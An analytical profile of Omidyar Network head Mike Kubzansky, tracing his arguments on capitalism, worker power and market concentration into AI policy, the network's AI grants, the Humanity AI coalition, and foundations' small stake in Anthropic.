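# Mike Kubzansky on AI and the power of technology companies

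## Capitalism and worker power, 2018 to 2022

Mike Kubzansky led Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, from March 2018 to April 2026. During that time he argued in essays, interviews and talks that the rules of the American economy give companies too much power over workers and the public, and he eventually applied this argument to artificial intelligence.

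Kubzansky joined Omidyar Network in May 2013 from Monitor Group, a consultancy where he had co-founded a practice on businesses serving low-income markets in developing countries. He had earlier worked for the World Bank and a telecoms start-up. He ran the network's research and strategy unit for five years. Omidyar Network (2018) announced that he would replace Matt Bannick as managing partner, a title later changed to chief executive. Michele Jawando, the network's president, succeeded him in April 2026, according to AP's *New CEO at Omidyar Network* (2026).

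Omidyar Network's *How We Work* explains that the firm combines a private foundation with a limited liability company because each can do different things. The foundation makes grants to nonprofits. The company can buy shares in start-ups and fund 501(c)(4) organizations, American nonprofits that may lobby far more freely than charities. So the firm can pay for a campaign against monopolies and also own part of a technology business. By early 2019 it had committed $1.4 billion to more than 700 organizations, about half as investments and half as grants.

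### A change of direction

In *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019), a February interview with the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, Kubzansky called the 2016 election "a wake-up call that the institutions of democracy are under threat." After he took over, the firm began its first strategic review in ten years. According to the interviewer, its leaders traced the new illiberal politics to capitalism's failure to share prosperity and thought technology was amplifying the resulting grievances. Kubzansky wanted the firm to work "upstream on the rules of the game."

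Kubzansky had set out the reasoning the previous October in *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?* He wrote that markets remain the best means known of delivering broad benefits but produce serious inequities without the right "guardrails", his usual word for the laws, standards and company practices that limit harm. He also criticized his own field. The network had specialized in impact investing, which seeks a social benefit alongside a financial return, and Kubzansky quoted Amit Bouri, head of an industry body for such investors, as saying that a thriving impact market means nothing inside a system that has failed.

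The firm reorganized accordingly. Between March 2018 and January 2020 it turned six of its programs into independent organizations and kept its work on the economy, technology and pluralism. It also backed its first state ballot initiative, a 2018 Maine measure to improve the pay and careers of home care workers, which voters rejected.

### The 2020 blueprint

In September 2020, six months into the pandemic, Omidyar Network published *Our Call to Reimagine Capitalism in America*. In the press release, Kubzansky said that capitalism in its current form had caused record income inequality, wide racial gaps in wealth and wages, sluggish productivity, and a decline in dynamism and innovation (Omidyar Network, 2020). He called these problems "a direct result of the markets we created and the choices we've made." The premise is that people build markets out of laws, norms and power, and can therefore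 build them differently.

The blueprint has five pillars. Audrey Stienon, a junior colleague of Kubzansky's, gave her own explanations of them in a series of posts in 2021.

The first is an economy grounded in new ideas, shared values and inalienable rights. In *Grounding Our Economy in a New Ideas and Values*, Stienon argued that since the 1970s Americans had ranked individual liberty above their other values, treated free markets as the way to get it, and judged society by output, profits and share prices. She wanted dignity, security, justice and sustainability to count as well.

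The second pillar is an explicitly anti-racist and inclusive economy. The network's example was the National Labor Relations Act, which Congress passed during the Great Depression to protect union organizing. The act excluded domestic and farm workers, and therefore many women and people of color.

The third pillar, counterweights to economic power, is the closest to Kubzansky's own themes. It calls for action against monopolies and for stronger unions and grassroots groups. Stienon reasoned that a market works when each side can refuse a bad exchange, and that someone who must take any job on offer cannot.

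For the fourth, a new balance between markets, government and communities, Stienon compared society to a three-legged stool. Each of the three tends toward concentrated power and needs the other two to check it. In her view, decades of deregulation and tax cuts had left the stool standing on the market alone.

The fifth pillar is resilience, meaning an economy that can absorb shocks such as pandemics, climate change and new technologies. Stienon asked for social insurance in bad times and for guardrails against companies that use the proceeds of past innovation to block the next competitor.

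The network said its pillars "are not specific policy proposals" but elements that any new settlement must take into account, according to *EBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment group calls for a new version of capitalism*, a CNBC report by Brian Schwartz. That makes the blueprint easy to agree with and hard to test. Enrique Dans, a business school professor who liked it, asked in Empirics Asia how anyone would put it into practice when the companies that gain from present rules also lobby to keep them. The network did take positions on particular laws elsewhere, endorsing the PRO Act of 2021, a federal bill to widen the right to organize and bargain collectively.

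Kubzansky criticized capitalism but was careful to call himself a capitalist. "We are fundamentally capitalists, who do want to re-imagine capitalism," he said that October on a podcast, Next Normal's *A Capitalism Insider Calling for Change with Mike Kubzansky* (2020). An unsigned page on the network's site more bluntly describes capitalism as "fundamentally broken."

### Shareholders, workers and bargaining power

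One of the argument's two main ideas is shareholder primacy, the view that company leaders should put shareholders' interests above everyone else's. Shareholders elect the board, which hires the chief executive and sets the executive's pay, often partly in shares. Employees usually have no vote. Defenders reply that a single goal keeps managers accountable, whereas a manager who answers to everybody can justify almost anything. Kubzansky criticized company leaders' incentives more than their character. He said in a release from Omidyar Network (2021) that market rules "reward decisions that generate financial returns for shareholders" whatever those decisions do to society. The network put at least $10 million over three years into changing those rules.

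It faced strong resistance. When the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives of large companies, broadened its definition of corporate purpose beyond shareholders, many business leaders and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board attacked it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Makeover for Capitalism*.

The other idea is worker power, the ability of employees to influence pay, conditions and decisions at work, through unions or other means. Kubzansky argued for it at most length in Omidyar Network's *It's Time to Give More Power Back to Working People* (2019), a question-and-answer piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The network created and paid for the piece as sponsored content, so it is good evidence of what he thought but no evidence that he could defend it against hard questioning. The figures come from a longer, unsigned 2020 paper, Omidyar Network's *Our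 Vision for the Future of Workers and Work*.

The argument is that pay and conditions are set by bargaining, and each side's leverage depends on what it can refuse. Employees can refuse together, through a union, or individually, by leaving for a better job. Unions have weakened, with membership falling from 20% of American workers in 1983 to 11% in 2017, when it was 6.5% in the private sector. Changing jobs has also become harder, because market concentration leaves fewer employers to choose from and non-compete agreements bar people from moving to a rival. Employers can then set terms alone. They hold wages down and pass risk to employees through unpredictable schedules, thin benefits and contractor status, which carries no minimum wage or unemployment insurance. Companies also spend some of their gains on political influence and use it to weaken labor law, which lowers workers' leverage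 further.

Kubzansky favored training, portable benefits and a higher minimum wage, but because of that loop, he thought such gains would last only if workers had the power to defend them.

Kubzansky saw the pandemic the same way. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Omidyar Network Commits $35 Million to Give Struggling Workers More Power* (2020), he said it was "actually not an accident" that low-paid workers were choosing between their health and their wages. When you strip workers and their organizations of power, he said, "this is what you get." He told CNBC that the country should use the attention on essential workers to raise their bargaining power.

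In its September release, the network budgeted $35 million for its whole capitalism program from 2019 to 2021. The Chronicle mistakenly described the full sum as a commitment to workers, but the program also covered new economic ideas, financial reform, corporate governance and grassroots groups. The share for workers must have been smaller, and the network did not publish it in either announcement. The network expected to have paid out more than $20 million in 100 grants by the end of 2020, or roughly $200,000 each. Recipients included the National Domestic Workers Alliance and a Harvard project on rewriting labor law.

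### Do the rules explain it?

Many economists would start with technology and trade instead. In their account, computers make graduates more productive and replace routine office and factory work, while imports remove more factory jobs. Pay at the top rises faster than other pay. People who lose mid-level jobs compete for work in shops, kitchens and care homes, which holds down wages in those jobs. These economists see the decline of unions as partly a side effect, because unionized industries shrank.

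The network conceded much of this. Its paper on workers lists technology and trade among the causes and grants that the broad trends are global, though it calls the United States "a particularly egregious example." Every rich country got computers and cheap imports, so American labor law would explain little if inequality had risen equally in all of them. But inequality rose less in some countries with broad collective bargaining, such as the Nordic countries. Labor rules may explain part of that difference, but only part, because those countries also tax and educate people differently.

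The network observed that wages were stagnant in care, retail, cleaning and transport, jobs that foreign trade can hardly replace. This is evidence against imports as the direct cause. It is weaker evidence against technology, because workers displaced by technology may move into these jobs and hold wages down.

The strongest evidence would come from comparing similar workers under different rules, such as cleaners with and without a union contract, or workers in neighboring states after one raises its minimum wage. In a competitive labor market, a forced raise should reduce employment. Where employers have been using their power to underpay, wages can rise, up to a point, without job losses. The network's paper makes no such comparison. It cites the grocery workers' union, which won higher pay during the pandemic, but one union's success in an emergency is not enough to support a claim about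 fifty years.

Kubzansky could reasonably reply that technology does not arrive independently of the rules. The paper quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the tax code gives a deduction to a company that replaces a person with a robot and nothing to one that retrains the person. But if every use of technology counts as a result of the rules, no evidence could count against the diagnosis.

His claim about productivity is weaker. In the 2019 interview he said that productivity "has gone way up in recent decades" without workers sharing in it, but in the 2020 release he listed "sluggish productivity" among capitalism's failures. Both can be true, since slow growth still adds up over forty years, but they call for different explanations. Weak bargaining power can explain who got the gains, but not why the gains were small. To explain that, the network needs its other argument, that dominant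 companies stifle competitors. But productivity growth also slowed in rich countries with stronger unions and different competition law, which counts against that argument. American rules probably explain a fair amount about how the country divides its income, but less about how fast that income grows.

### Technology in the early argument

The third pillar's attack on monopoly already covered the dominant technology platforms, and Stienon's explanation of it mentioned consumers who must hand over personal data because they have no alternative product. The program's grantees included the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, which both campaign against monopoly. In *Charting a Course For More Inclusive and Equitable Societies*, published the same week as the blueprint, Kubzansky pointed readers to the network's policy papers on anti-competitive practices at Facebook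 and Google and called for "rules, guardrails, and norms" to steer technology toward the common good. But technology and the economy were separate programs at the time, and he did not combine them in one argument until a 2023 essay.

Kubzansky discussed AI mainly as a threat to jobs. In the 2019 sponsored piece, he predicted that, unchecked, "many business leaders will choose AI over people." He argued that chief executives would not move so quickly if employees had financial control of companies or a majority of board seats. Such control would go much further than the consultation with workers that he later asked of employers.

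The network's paper of the following year raised a difficulty that he had not addressed. Workers with more power cost more to employ, which may give companies a reason to replace them with AI. The paper acknowledges these "complex dynamics" but does not discuss them further. If a union can bargain only over wages, each raise it wins makes AI look cheaper by comparison. The two positions are therefore compatible only if workers win a say over whether and how a company automates, as well as over pay.

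## The 2023 essay and the network's turn to AI

Kubzansky first combined his criticism of the economy with his worries about technology in *Reimagining Our High-Tech World* (2023), an essay published under his name alone. It was the cover story of the fall issue of the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine for people who run and fund social causes. Omidyar Network paid to make the essay free to read, according to the magazine's page for Kubzansky.

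Kubzansky wrote that Americans had let digital technology grow for decades without deciding what kind of society it should serve. He wanted them to decide that first and then steer technology, including generative AI, toward that goal. He thought lawmakers regretted having left social media alone and could still act early on AI. He organized the essay around five questions, on ideas, participation, ethics and transparency, policy, and finance.

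### Ideas and participation

Kubzansky's answer on ideas started from the 2020 blueprint's complaint about the philosophy of free markets and shareholder profits. He added that digital technology matured when that philosophy was at its peak, so lawmakers mostly left the technology alone. He extended the complaint to personal data, saying that companies sell it as a commodity and that people who refuse consent lose access to services they need every day.

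He therefore wanted society to treat data less as property and more as a public good. His example was Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit through which drivers for Uber and similar companies pool the data those companies collect about them and use it to press for better pay. But drivers who control their data in order to bargain with it are acting much more like owners. A public good in the economist's sense is something nobody can be kept from using, such as street lighting, and few people want their location history to be open to everyone. Kubzansky wanted both more privacy and more sharing, so he proposed giving qualified researchers data without personal identifiers. This helps, although outsiders have often identified people by matching such data with other records.

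On participation, he reported that 80% of technology executives are men and 82% are white, while 3% are Latino and 2% are Black. He linked this imbalance to products that work worse for everyone else, such as facial recognition software that makes more mistakes on women and people with darker skin. Most of the remedies he favored concerned hiring and who gets funding to start companies.

His example only partly supports him. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at MIT, exposed the problem in 2018 by testing commercial systems on a balanced set of faces, and the companies then cut their error rates without first replacing their executives. Who did the testing mattered a good deal, but a public test worked much faster than a change in the workforce would have.

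### What AI developers can disclose

Kubzansky wanted ethical codes to govern technology, as they do medicine. He praised companies that employ ethicists but thought the ethicists needed the power to act on what they found. He also suggested that governments buy only from companies that meet ethical standards. Oddly, he wanted ethical guidelines to ensure that encryption does not block "legitimate access by law enforcement", although security researchers have long warned that criminals can also use an opening made for the police.

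Kubzansky's sharpest criticism was about transparency. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had said it was too hard to share how their models make decisions. He called this "not credible" and argued that companies already share data with the government through EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for financial filings, which anyone can download.

EDGAR is a good comparison for some of what he wanted. A developer knows what data it trained a model on, how much computing power it used, which tests it ran and what the results were. It can publish all this voluntarily or because the law requires it. OpenAI cited competition and safety, not difficulty, when it withheld such details about GPT-4 in March 2023. But EDGAR works because companies must file, accountants agree on what the figures mean, auditors check them, and executives who lie risk prosecution.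 Nothing comparable existed for tests of AI models in 2023, and creating it would have been harder than building the software.

Explaining how a model reached a particular output is much harder. The model computes it from billions of numbers set during training, and almost none of them means anything alone, so the developer can read every number and still not know why the model recommended turning down a loan. Researchers can now trace parts of the computation in large models, but they can't fully explain a typical answer, and a model's own written explanation may not match what it computed. The developers' objection was credible on this point, because better record-keeping would not solve the problem.

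Kubzansky could have argued instead that some decisions require reasons. American law already requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals should not use the model to make them, even if the explanation is hard to find.

### Market concentration

On his fourth question, policy, Kubzansky argued that weak competition policy had let Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grow too powerful. Together they spent roughly $69 million a year on lobbying in the United States, and in August 2022 their shares were worth almost $8.5 trillion, "larger than the sovereign economy of Germany or Japan." In his view this power limits innovation and discourages lawmakers from holding the companies to account, the same loop he had described for labor.

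The $8.5 trillion figure is about right for that month, but Kubzansky was wrong to compare it with a country's output. Market value is what investors will pay at one moment for all the profits they expect a company ever to make, while output is the value of what a country produces in a year. The five companies' sales in 2022 came to about $1.5 trillion, while Germany produced about $4 trillion. Even sales overstate the companies' relative size, because national output leaves out whatever a business buys from others. Their market value also fell by about a quarter between August and the end of the year, as interest rates rose, without making people any less dependent on Google.

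The lobbying figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was less than 2% of all reported federal lobbying spending in 2022. However, the figure leaves out spending by trade associations and most state lobbying.

A better test of a company's power is whether it can raise prices or let its product get worse without losing customers. It also helps to know how large its market share is, how long it has held that share, and how much a rival would have to spend to take it away. A federal judge relied on this kind of evidence in August 2024, when he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American searches and had paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Omidyar Network welcomed the ruling in *Three important lessons we're applying to our new tech-focused strategy* (2024).

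For AI, the equivalent facts are who controls the advanced chips and data centers, and whether a start-up can train a leading model without a dominant company's money. OpenAI released ChatGPT before any of the five had a comparable product, but it used Microsoft's money and computers to do it. That makes OpenAI a weaker counterexample than it appears to Kubzansky's claim that concentration limits innovation.

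### Regulation and innovation

Kubzansky denied that lawmakers have to choose between regulation and innovation. Banking and biomedicine are both heavily regulated, he wrote, yet financial technology became one of the largest and fastest-growing categories of venture investment, and mRNA vaccines against COVID took "less than nine months" to develop and roll out.

Eleven months is more accurate, since scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and American regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccine on December 11. The total is less than nine months only if the count starts in March, when Pfizer and BioNTech announced their partnership. The circumstances were also unusual. Regulators used an emergency procedure that accepted about two months of safety follow-up, governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and the underlying research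 was decades old. Evidently, a strict regulator can move fast when the state treats the work as urgent and pays for it.

Fintech is a worse example. Many fintech companies grew without becoming banks by working through a small licensed bank that carries most of the legal duties, so they owe part of their growth to gaps in the rules. When Synapse, a company that connected fintech apps to banks, collapsed in 2024, many customers lost access to their savings.

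The best replies to Kubzansky's case come from opponents of the laws his network supported. Technology companies and venture capitalists warn that separate rules in every state will harm innovation, strangle start-ups and give China an advantage, according to Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*. The China argument applies mainly to rules that slow the most advanced models, and hardly at all to rules on how landlords screen tenants.

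The point about start-ups is harder to answer for someone who wants to curb the largest companies, because compliance has fixed costs that Google can pay far more easily than a company with ten employees. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three fellow economists, found that after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, it drove about a third of the available apps out of the Google Play store, and the arrival of new ones fell by half.

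Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Europe's Digital Markets Act, which Kubzansky held up as a model, applies only to the largest platforms and, among other things, bars them from favoring their own products over competitors'. He also wanted people to stop judging technology by its speed and scale alone, which would let them accept regulation that slows the industry somewhat. Many citizens seem willing to accept that. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, found in a survey of six countries that people did not favor deregulation to let AI innovation proceed unchecked.

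The essay does not discuss the American constitution, under which courts can block a rule about what a platform shows its users even if the rule does no harm to innovation. Kubzansky praised California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which requires online platforms to consider children's interests. In September 2023, weeks after the essay appeared, a federal judge blocked the act, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech.

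### Venture capital

Kubzansky's last question was about the investors behind technology companies. He quoted Evan Armstrong, a former venture capitalist, who wrote that a large fund hoping to multiply its money three to five times looks for start-ups that can go public at more than $50 billion. Only 48 listed technology companies were worth that much.

A $1.5 billion fund that wants to triple its money needs $4.5 billion back. Since most start-ups return little, much of that has to come from one success. If the fund owns a tenth of that company when it sells, the company must be worth $45 billion for that stake to bring in the full $4.5 billion. Investors therefore have reason to push start-ups toward dominance. Kubzansky described how they cover a start-up's losses while it undercuts competitors that have to rely on their own revenue.

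He wanted more patient forms of finance. He also wanted limited partners to use their leverage over venture capitalists, who need their money. Limited partners are the pension funds, endowments and other investors that put money into funds that others manage, and many of them already represent a broad public.

But his main example counts against this remedy. Indie.vc, a fund that Omidyar Network had backed, made smaller investments in established start-ups without taking an initial stake, so that founders could build their businesses without rushing to pay off investors. It closed because institutional limited partners, the investors Kubzansky was counting on, did not want to put in enough money for it to grow. Pension fund managers owe their members a return, and they will probably press for restraint only if they believe it pays or if the law lets them consider other goals. Kubzansky did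 not say how to bring about either condition.

### Extinction risk and nearer harms

Kubzansky mentioned extinction risk several times without saying how likely he thought it was. He contrasted "grand claims of existential risk" with "real concerns about racial bias and disinformation", ranking the second above the first without giving an argument. He then cited the May 2023 statement in which more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He used it to show that even the industry wanted guardrails, relying on the signatories' authority without addressing their main claim. He mentioned the replacement of workers by AI, his great worry in 2019, only in a parenthesis.

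Omidyar Network took a broader view in its principles on generative AI, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future*. The unsigned, undated text lists bioweapons among the harms to prevent, along with bias, disinformation and the loss of whole occupations. But when the network began spending money, it put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), it had commissioned focus groups, whose participants wanted racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property to come first.

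Focus groups are a reasonable way to learn what people worry about, but they are poor evidence of how probable a catastrophe is. Better reasons for the choice are that bias and deepfakes were already hurting people and that a small funder can do more about them. But the larger risk remained. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement and told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction were "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss them. Funders can partly avoid choosing between the two kinds of harm, since independent audits and legal liability are useful against both.

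### Criticism of the network's campaigns

Critics have mostly attacked the source of the money. Eric Nee, editor of the Stanford Social Innovation Review, remarked in his introduction to the essay that the Omidyars had made their billions in digital technology. Inside Philanthropy's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019) found it striking that the network gave $1 million to an anti-monopoly fund when Pierre Omidyar sat on eBay's board and was one of its largest shareholders.

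The conservative Washington Examiner made this an accusation in *This billionaire could gain from the 'anti-monopoly' summit he's sponsoring*. Omidyar held 23 million eBay shares in 2020, and the network was sponsoring a conference whose speakers wanted antitrust action against Amazon, one of eBay's main competitors. A spokeswoman replied that the network had long supported antitrust enforcement because it spurs innovation, but this does not address the shares. The conflict of interest is real, but it explains only part of what the network does, since it is hard to see what eBay gains from campaigns about AI in the workplace. Who pays for the conference also has no bearing on whether Amazon abuses its position.

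Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made a different complaint to Pluribus News. He said the network funds several nonprofits that together create "an echo chamber", so that one funder sounds like many voices. He has a point. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for laws against large technology companies, was initially funded mainly by Omidyar Network and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, according to Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022). The network also funded that advocacy arm. Legislators who hear from both groups should know that they have shared a funder.

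The industry does the same. Large technology companies fund groups such as NetChoice, and the Tech Oversight Project saw itself as a response to such groups. Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president at the network, told Pluribus News that the network's money amounted to "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with the industry's. That answer is fair about scale but doesn't address how clearly the groups disclose their common funder.

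Other attacks were more partisan. The Washington Free Beacon's *Mystery Solved* (2023) criticized $509,500 in grants to Accountable Tech, which had urged companies to stop advertising on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The Free Beacon found the grants in a list that Omidyar's foundation had published.

### From principles to strategy

The network's strategy moved in the same direction as the essay, but its texts on the subject have no byline. They reflect the network's views, which Kubzansky approved or at least allowed as chief executive, but he may not have written them.

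The generative AI text sets out three principles. The first is that people from different backgrounds should take part in shaping AI, so that power over it does not rest with a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy." The second is that AI should extend what people can do rather than replace jobs wholesale, and that shareholders should not be the only ones to profit. The third, which Kubzansky had also argued, is that regulation and innovation can coexist. The network warned that society had only two to three years before models became too sophisticated and too embedded to audit or inspect, attributing this only to "most accounts."

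Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI that December, in an unsigned release that quotes Kubzansky. The money was part of an effort by ten foundations, which the Ford Foundation put at more than $200 million. Some of the first grants went to Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, and to the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers members of the public to discuss how to govern AI. AI Now received money for research on concentrated power in the industry. Economic Security Project Action was to design a "public option", generative AI that the public sector would offer as an alternative to companies' products. The network also planned to use the kind of finance that Kubzansky had just criticized, by investing in venture funds that backed AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and batteries.

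Another grant went to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a union body, to bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators. The network also wanted to support arrangements that let workers decide how AI changes their jobs. In its 2020 paper on workers, it had not worked out how they would have this say over automation.

In July 2024 Omidyar Network (2024) ended its three programs, on technology, the economy and belonging, and said it would work only on digital technology. It set aside a quarter of its 2025 program budget for final grants to organizations it would stop supporting. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also ruled out funding for work on the "downstream effects" of technology or for applications in fields such as health and education.

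Dropping the economy program fits awkwardly with the essay. If technology companies behave badly because economic rules put shareholders first, then a funder that drops such a program has stopped working on the cause of that behavior. The network answered that it would carry the economic work over into the new strategy, including its efforts on competition, investors and worker power. That may be enough for technology companies, but it leaves out the care workers and cleaners who featured prominently in its earlier case.

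The new mission was to bend the "digital revolution toward shared power, prosperity, and possibility." Omidyar Network's *Unpacking our new mission* (2024) says that companies and their investors hold most of the power over technology, and that the government should have more control over technology's direction because it represents the people. The earlier principles had warned against concentrated power in governments as well as in companies.

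The danger became concrete in March 2026, when the Trump administration retaliated against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to give the government unrestricted military use of its technology, according to an AP report in Action News Jax, *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026). AP receives money from the network for its coverage of AI. Elected governments don't always use their control in the public interest, so the network's mission needs courts, legislatures and independent agencies to keep that control close to the public interest.

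Kubzansky shaped this strategy with others. Omidyar Network (2026) called Michele Jawando "a central architect" of it when announcing that she would succeed him.

### Humanity AI

Jawando also played the more visible role in Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement quotes her and MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, but not Kubzansky. He told AP that she had brought in funders that had been less active on AI, such as the Doris Duke and Lumina foundations.

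The coalition works on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Much of its money consists of grants that each foundation makes itself, and only part goes into a shared pool, although Pluribus News described the coalition as a $500 million fund. The announcement does not give Omidyar Network's share or how much of the total the foundations would have spent on AI anyway, so it is difficult to tell how much the coalition adds to the network's own $30 million.

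Spread evenly over five years, $500 million is $100 million a year, more than Kubzansky had reported the five largest technology companies spending on lobbying annually. But the money has to cover everything from classrooms to national security, and the industry can spend far more when it wants to. Kubzansky conceded to AP that technology companies will always outspend philanthropy. Those companies may soon lead in philanthropy too. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

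Humanity AI hired Beth Goldberg, from Google's Jigsaw unit, as its first executive director in July 2026. In September Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for a share of $10 million, or 2% of the total, for projects in which communities decide how to build, govern or use AI, or challenge AI that does not serve them.

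## The stake in Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

In a 2023 essay, Kubzansky asked investors to restrain technology companies, and within months he tried to become one himself. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and took him back days later. Soon afterwards Kubzansky heard that Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, was raising money. He called someone he knew there and asked whether the company would like a shareholder who was "there for the returns, but also for the impact considerations." He told the story in *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, an April 2024 article in ImpactAlpha, a trade publication for impact investors.

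Kubzansky was too late for that round, in which Anthropic raised $750 million, but he soon got a call back saying that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares. He phoned Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, and after that nearly a dozen other foundation heads.

Three funders went ahead in March 2024. Ford put in $5 million and Kubzansky's network $1.5 million, while a smaller New York funder, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, added $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 Anthropic shares, less than 1% of a sale that raised $884 million. The largest buyer, according to Unchained, was a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates, which spent close to $500 million.

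Two later ImpactAlpha articles, *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* and *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, put the combined stake at $5 million, a figure that probably comes from mistaking Ford's part for the whole. The original $7.5 million is almost certainly right. The shares cost about $30 each, so $5 million would have bought only 167,000. Omidyar Network (2024) announced a purchase of "just under 50,000 shares" in a sentence that reads as if all three funders had bought that many between them, but that is the number its own $1.5 million would buy.

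ImpactAlpha is the main source on the stake, and it has financial ties to the buyers. It disclosed in 2024 that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored several of its projects and that Ford was an investor in it. Nathan Cummings is a founding partner of one of ImpactAlpha's platforms, according to *Rey Ramsey on moving from false choices to authentic leadership on AI*. The 2024 article reported doubts about the deal. ImpactAlpha later said the stake had given the funders "greater visibility into the industry" but gave no example, so that statement deserves more caution.

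### A seat for workers

Kubzansky mainly asked that workers have "a seat at the table" when companies deploy AI. He accepted that AI would make some jobs redundant, but thought it could make others more valuable and better paid, and he wanted workers present when employers decided which jobs would be affected in each way. He suggested that Anthropic might give its customers a toolkit of best practices. The three funders also hoped to talk with Anthropic regularly and to raise concerns as investors as well as advocates.

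He was asking for much less than the employee control he had favored in 2019, and Anthropic could grant only part of the request because it sells its Claude models to employers but doesn't run their workplaces. A toolkit could reach many employers cheaply, and some would use it, if only because staff who help plan a new system are less likely to resist it. But an employer who doesn't want to consult anyone can ignore it. By Kubzansky's own account of bargaining, workers need something they can refuse, and advice to their employer doesn't give them that.

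Anthropic could instead require customers to consult their staff as a condition of sale. It already restricts what customers may do with Claude, and in 2026 it risked a large government contract over such restrictions. But it would struggle to check whether a warehouse company had listened to its staff, and the company could buy from a competitor. A law would bind every supplier and employer. Unions can also negotiate for themselves. In 2023 the AFL-CIO's technology institute, which the network funds, agreed with Microsoft to work together on AI in the workplace.

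Chris Jurgens, a colleague of Kubzansky's at the network, said in February 2026 that its engagement with Anthropic had been productive. ImpactAlpha reported that he praised the company's openness about its model and about the economic effects it expected. His praise is not evidence that the investors changed anything the company did.

### Influence without votes

Kubzansky acknowledged that the stake would bring little influence, telling ImpactAlpha, "We're under no illusions." The funders paid from their standard investment pools and had no side letters, the separate agreements through which an investor can obtain extra rights. Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón noted in a guest article for ImpactAlpha, *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, that the stake also gave the funders no specific governance or voting rights.

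The stake was also tiny. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a May 2026 funding round at $589.01 a share, which valued the company at $965 billion. That implies about 1.6 billion shares, of which 250,000 would be 0.015%.

Several foundations that Kubzansky called were interested but could not get approval before the auction deadlines. A couple pulled out because they doubted the investment would achieve anything. He recalled them asking, "They've got so much money. What do they need our money for?" Their objection was even stronger than they made it sound, because the funders bought existing shares. The $7.5 million went to FTX's bankruptcy estate rather than to Anthropic, so it could not pay for any safety research.

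The case for the purchase therefore rests on what the funders could say as shareholders. Andrea Armeni of New York University told Resner and Negrón that they could have "an outsized voice" and hold Anthropic to its commitments as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Susan Mac Cormac, a corporate governance lawyer, thought the key was to give such investors a voice at board level and to lock in the company's mission, but the three funders had no means of doing either.

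They did have well-known names. An executive has some reason to take a call from the Ford Foundation, because Ford's public criticism would be embarrassing and its approval is worth having.

### When would they sell?

The funders all acknowledged the danger of "impact washing", in which a company gains a reputation for doing good that its conduct does not justify. They had already praised Anthropic. Omidyar Network's announcement described the company as "recognized for its commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety." Roy Swan, who runs Ford's mission investments, said it put safety ahead of getting to market quickly. Each funder told ImpactAlpha that it was prepared to sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values.

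The funders did not say what would count as failure, which considerably weakens their threat to sell. A sale just moves the shares to another owner and costs Anthropic nothing. Only the seller's public explanation can hurt the company, and after a large gain even that may sound like an excuse for taking profits. The funders could have avoided this by naming their conditions in advance.

Anthropic gave them a plausible reason in February 2026, when it loosened its responsible scaling policy, which sets out its public commitments on the safety measures its models require. According to ImpactAlpha, the revision relaxed the safety threshold a product must meet before release. Anthropic explained that the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions had made little headway in the federal government.

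This is close to the case the funders had described, in which a company known for safety weakens a safety commitment under competitive pressure. Rey Ramsey, president of Nathan Cummings, told ImpactAlpha that all AI companies face complex choices and that "standing by values is important." He added, "We stand by the company." Kubzansky said the network was as confident as ever in Anthropic's future. Neither man addressed the new policy directly in the remarks ImpactAlpha published.

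They could have defended keeping the stake on the grounds that a company that holds back alone may lose customers to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Anthropic blamed the change partly on the lack of public rules, which supports Kubzansky's case for them. But accepting competition as an excuse for this weaker commitment would mean accepting it for the next one too, and the promise to sell would no longer mean much.

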